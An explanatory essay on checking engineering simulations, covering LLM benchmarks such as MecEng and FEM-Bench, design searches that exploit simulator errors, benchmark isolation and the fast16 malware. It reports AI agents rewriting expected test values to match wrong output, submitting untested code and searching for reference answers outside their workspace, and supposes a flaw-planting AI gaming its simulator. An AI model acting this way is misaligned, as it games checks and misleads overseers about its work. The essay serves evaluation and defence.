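Labelling hundreds of flawed designs takes hundreds of simulation models, and an evaluator may want a language model to write them. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often simulation models written this way are correct. In its benchmark, MecEng, a language model gets a written description of a mechanical system, such as a pendulum or a simple car, and has to write a program that simulates it in Exudyn, a code for connected moving bodies. Software then compares the parts' connections, properties and motion with those in an expert's version.

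The benchmark has 50 rigid-body tasks, and each language model attempted every task with 20 sets of random values. The eight best open-weight models (those anyone can download) failed to produce a working simulation in 9.9% of attempts. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran without an error message but failed the comparison. That is almost one in five of the simulations that ran.

The 17.1% is somewhat too high as a measure of physical mistakes. In 12.6% of attempts, the simulation ran but its motion differed from the expert's. In the other 4.5%, the motion matched but another check failed. Some of these may have been sound, because the comparison can reject a correct model that represents the system in an unexpected way, such as with a separate spring and damper instead of a combined one.

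Better language models seem to reduce visible failures faster than hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken, failed to produce a working simulation in 0.3% of attempts, but in 8.3% the simulation ran but failed the comparison. It did worse on tasks with deformable parts, completing 65.4% of them. In one of these tasks, the models had to stand a table on the ground. The table's position was measured from the centre of its top, so they had to raise it by the length of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many raised it only by the length of the legs, which left the feet below the floor.

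The experts made mistakes too. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that, on the rigid-body tasks, the best commercial model exposed roughly as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference programs as it made itself. They found these errors by examining the tasks that the best models had failed, and needed several rounds of corrections. A model that made the same mistake as the expert would have passed the task, so this check would have missed the error.

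### Why an AI agent's own tests pass

An AI agent that tests its own simulation code may repeat the code's mistakes in the tests. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this with an extension of FEM-Bench. Its 17 tasks involve writing finite-element code for problems such as yielding metal, bending plates and vibrating structures. Fifteen language models attempted each task five times without being able to run their code. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of attempts, and the weakest in 32.9%.

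Hamdi and colleagues also asked the models to write tests for such code. A test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty one assigned to it. Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, but only 49.9% of its tests were successful, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's.

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code. With the simpler of two agent programs, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5% chance of getting a task right at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting it right all three times. The higher figure is relevant only to a user who can tell which attempt is correct.

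The agents submitted 249 programs that failed the independent evaluation. Hamdi and colleagues used AI judges to classify the weaknesses in the agents' own checks.

| Weakness | Share of failed programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of test case | 73.1% | The agent tested a solver only on an undistorted cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Reliance on general properties | 70.3% | The agent took symmetry and similar properties as proof that the solver was correct |
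| Tests that share the code's mistake | 28.5% | The agent misread a material property in the same way in both |
| Tests changed to fit the result | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after testing | 6.0% | The agent submitted a revision that it had never run |
| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | The permitted error exceeded the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

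(A program can have several weaknesses. The three judges chose identical labels for only 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth model decided the rest, so the shares are approximate.)

Hamdi and colleagues conclude that agents need an external oracle, independent of whoever wrote the code. They approximated this by having GPT-6 Astra write the code and Fable 5.1 test it. Fable worked from the task description, could run the program but not read its source code, and alone decided when to submit it. The pair got 79 of 85 attempts right. Its estimated chance of succeeding three times out of three was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each worked alone without running any code.

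Neither model was also tested working alone as an agent, so some of that gain may come from being able to run the code rather than from having a separate tester. The tester also approved six incorrect programs. For labelling flaws, a second AI system is a useful reviewer, but the expected results should come from known solutions or measurements wherever these exist.

### Designs that exploit the simulator

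Even a well-built simulator has errors, and a search for the best simulated design tends to pick designs that those errors make look better than they are. Suppose the errors in a computed stress have a standard deviation of 10 MPa, and the true stress in every bracket a designer is considering exceeds the yield strength by 10 MPa. Each bracket has a 16% chance of an error large enough to make it pass. If the errors are independent and the designer tries 20 brackets, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes and the designer keeps a bracket that will yield in service.

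A second simulator with errors equally large but unrelated to the first's would pass the chosen bracket only 16% of the time. This protection disappears if the designer can also run the second simulator during the search, because they would then need only about 40 tries, on average, to find a bracket that passes both.

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes an attempt to find the arrangement of solar panels that would collect the most energy on a June day in Boston. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated the shape, and a simulator of sunlight and shadows scored each result. The first search found designs about four times as good as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air, where light could pass beneath them. This was possible because the simulator had no rule that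 panels need support.

The team added a check that starts from the panels touching the ground, moves to every panel that shares a corner with one already reached, and heavily penalises a design if any panel is not reached. This stops panels from floating but doesn't show that the structure could carry its own weight.

The next search produced slivers and stacks of panels with gaps of less than a millimetre. The simulator traced rays from a limited number of points and did not treat such closely spaced panels as solid. In the simulation, light passed through them, so several panels could collect the same sunlight.

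In response, Brenner and colleagues had a coding agent and a human expert check the best designs from each search for impossible physics. The agent then changed the simulator or the scoring rules, and the team searched again. The final winner collected 2.9% more energy than an earlier human design with the same panel area. But that score came from the patched version of the same simulator, and an unnoticed error could account for the difference. A picture of a design can reveal floating panels, but not that a bracket's computed stress is 5% too low.

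Learned surrogates are open to the same problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom*, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player discovered ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks did not work in the real game because they depended on situations unlike the imitation's training data, where its predictions were wrong. A surrogate that predicts stress or drag could fail in the same way if a search program used it to choose designs.

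A design can also score well on a physical test without doing what was intended. In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, an automated search tried to configure a real circuit to produce a steady wave. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was acting as a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to score well, but an oscilloscope showed that the output was unsteady.

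An AI system that plants flaws could exploit a simulator too, if its score depends on simulated failure and it can run the simulator itself. It might choose changes that cause failure only in the simulation, such as a perfectly sharp corner on a fine mesh. Its score would then partly measure its skill at finding simulator errors. The organisers should label its final designs using a different simulator that the system has never been able to query.

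### Keeping designers away from the judge

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) is a benchmark of 47 tasks in which AI agents repeatedly improve an engineering design, such as a truss or a schedule for charging a battery. It has three safeguards against cheating:

- *Isolation*: agents cannot change the programs or reference data that judge their designs, and each design runs in a temporary folder containing only the files it is allowed to use.
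- *Independent scoring*: the score comes from the judging program's own output, so a design cannot report a false score for itself.
- *Varied tests*: where possible, the judge uses several random inputs or operating scenarios and checks the result separately, for example by solving the finite-element problem again.

People also review each task and its judging program before the benchmark accepts it.

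In early runs of the FEM-Bench study, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues moved them into a sealed-off container. Such isolation would not have stopped the search that produced the floating solar panels, which never altered the simulator but submitted shapes that it evaluated incorrectly. *Frontier-Eng* therefore goes too far in claiming that agents cannot raise their battery score without improving the charging physics, because its simplified battery model could still be wrong in ways that an agent might find by trial and error.

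Varied tests give more protection, though less if the agent knows them in advance. In a task on running a data centre, *Frontier-Eng* shows agents the simulator's equations and the four scenarios that determine the score. A policy could do well under those four weather and electricity patterns but badly under a different one.

### Malware that altered simulations

A simulator can also give wrong answers because someone has tampered with it. In April 2026, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk of the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of *fast16*, malware that altered the results of engineering calculations while the software running them appeared to work normally. Its oldest parts appear to date from around 2005, about two years before Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

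The target of the Fast16 malware was uncertain at first. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, published within days, considered the simulation program LS-DYNA a likely target but had no solid evidence. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. According to Symantec, the malware acted only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, after the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding nuclear weapon. Symantec concludes that the attackers were almost certainly trying to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

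Ordinary test problems would have missed the tampering because they don't produce those conditions. Simulations of a loaded beam, a car crash or a small explosion in air would have given correct results on an infected computer. Even a large and careful set of such tests would have shown only that the program was accurate under conditions the attackers hadn't targeted. Comparing a flawed design with the same design without the flaw might not help either, because tampering that depends on physical conditions could affect the results for only one of them.

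The effect on the victims is unknown. Symantec points out that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the malware changed some output values but not others that depend on them. It also found signs that the attackers had added support for an older version of the software after a newer one. Users may have seen strange results and gone back to the older version. This is speculation, but it suggests testing the balance of forces and energy in the actual simulation as well as in the test problems.

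### What each check catches

No single check covers misbuilt models, exploited errors and tampering.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with known solutions | Coding mistakes, wrong units and inaccurate elements | Errors that appear only under other conditions |
| Cases that must fail | A criterion or tolerance that accepts almost anything | Errors that do not affect those cases |
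| A second, independently written code | Mistakes and quirks of one program | Mistakes in a shared specification or theory |
| Load cases withheld from the designer | Designs tuned to the known cases | Simulator errors that are present in every case |
| Software integrity checks | Altered or unapproved software | Honest mistakes in the code or inputs |

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines some of these checks in a system where language models design beams, trusses and frames. The system's three layers of verification cover the solver, the model and the finished design.

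The solver has to pass ten tests, two for each of five types of structure. Where an exact formula exists, the solver's result must be within 1% of the formula's value. For more complicated structures, it must be within 2% to 3% of the result from a separate model in ANSYS, another simulation program. The tests run again whenever anyone changes the solver.

These tolerances limit which flaws the solver can label. A bracket 7.8 mm thick would carry 247 MPa, only 1.4% below its yield strength of 250 MPa. A 1% error would not change that verdict, but a 3% error could. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee 1% accuracy on a more complicated part.

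The tests must resemble the designs that the evaluator wants to label. In one FEM-Bench task, the first version of Fable 5.1's program matched an exact solution to about one part in 100 billion, but only for a material that deformed by the same amount everywhere. GPT-6 Astra, acting as the tester, tried other loads and meshes and exposed two mistakes. In one of these tests, it shifted the part's whole boundary by the same distance, and the interior moved by a different amount when it should have moved with the boundary.

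Luo and colleagues' second layer checks the structural model before it runs. Software confirms that the model has nodes, loads and at least one support condition. An unstable model can pass this check, since a flat frame needs at least three support conditions to stop it from sliding or turning. The system therefore also shows the user a picture of the structure, with its dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation. The user might notice that the language model has confused the length of one span with the length of the whole beam.

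In the third layer, software compares the finished design with limits on stress, deflection and slenderness from design codes. If the design breaks a limit, the language model receives the size of the violation and tries again, up to ten times. Luo and colleagues report that this raised compliance from 56.8% to 98.6% over 44 cases. The same checker appears to have produced those percentages. If so, they measure how often designs pass that checker. Only a separate check could show how many violations the checker misses, as with the circuit flaws that one check both selected and scored.

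Test cases that must fail take little effort to run but are easy to overlook. For the steel bracket under the yield criterion, the simulator should pass the 10 mm plate and fail the 6 mm one. If someone had entered the load as 50 N instead of 500 N, the 6 mm plate would show a stress of only 42 MPa and pass, which would reveal the mistake. The 10 mm plate alone would not reveal it, because that plate passes under either load. Evaluators can test their other checks similarly, by deliberately entering a wrong load or stiffness and seeing whether any check catches it.

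A second code gives the most protection if different people write it from the original requirements, without seeing the first model. Gerstmayr and colleagues suggest comparing independently generated models, possibly in different simulation programs. A second ray tracer with another way of detecting shadows would probably have rejected the stacked solar panels. But the two models can still share a mistake or leave out the same physics. Using two programs also doesn't rule out tampering, because an engineer on an infected network who compared LS-DYNA with AUTODYN might have been comparing two altered results.

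Withheld load cases test whether a design works across its whole specification. The evaluator can publish the requirement, such as 500 N anywhere along the bracket's edge, and keep the exact test positions secret. If a design fails at 10% of the permitted positions, testing 22 random positions has a 90% chance of finding a failure. As with other load cases, the organisers should fix these positions before anyone plants a flaw. For the solar panels, a winter day would have been a revealing withheld case, because one design tilted its panels by exactly 19°, the angle between the midday Sun and the vertical on the day used for scoring. Testing more dates would not have exposed the floating panels, because the simulator allowed them to float on any date.

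The simplest integrity check on the software itself is to compare a digital fingerprint of the installed program with the supplier's. This would catch a replaced file, but it could have missed fast16, which altered the program as the computer loaded it. Symantec recommends regularly listing the drivers on each computer, investigating any that are unsigned or unfamiliar, and blocking unapproved programs. Evaluators should also fingerprint their own scripts and input files, so they can confirm that the version they tested is the one that produces the labels.

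Repeating a calculation on a second computer is a good precaution only if that computer is isolated from the first. Fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network, so a colleague's computer might have given the same false result. It is safer to use a computer that has never been connected to that network, with software installed from a fresh copy. The evaluator should rerun a random sample of the actual design pairs on it, because tampering as selective as fast16's might not affect a standard test problem.
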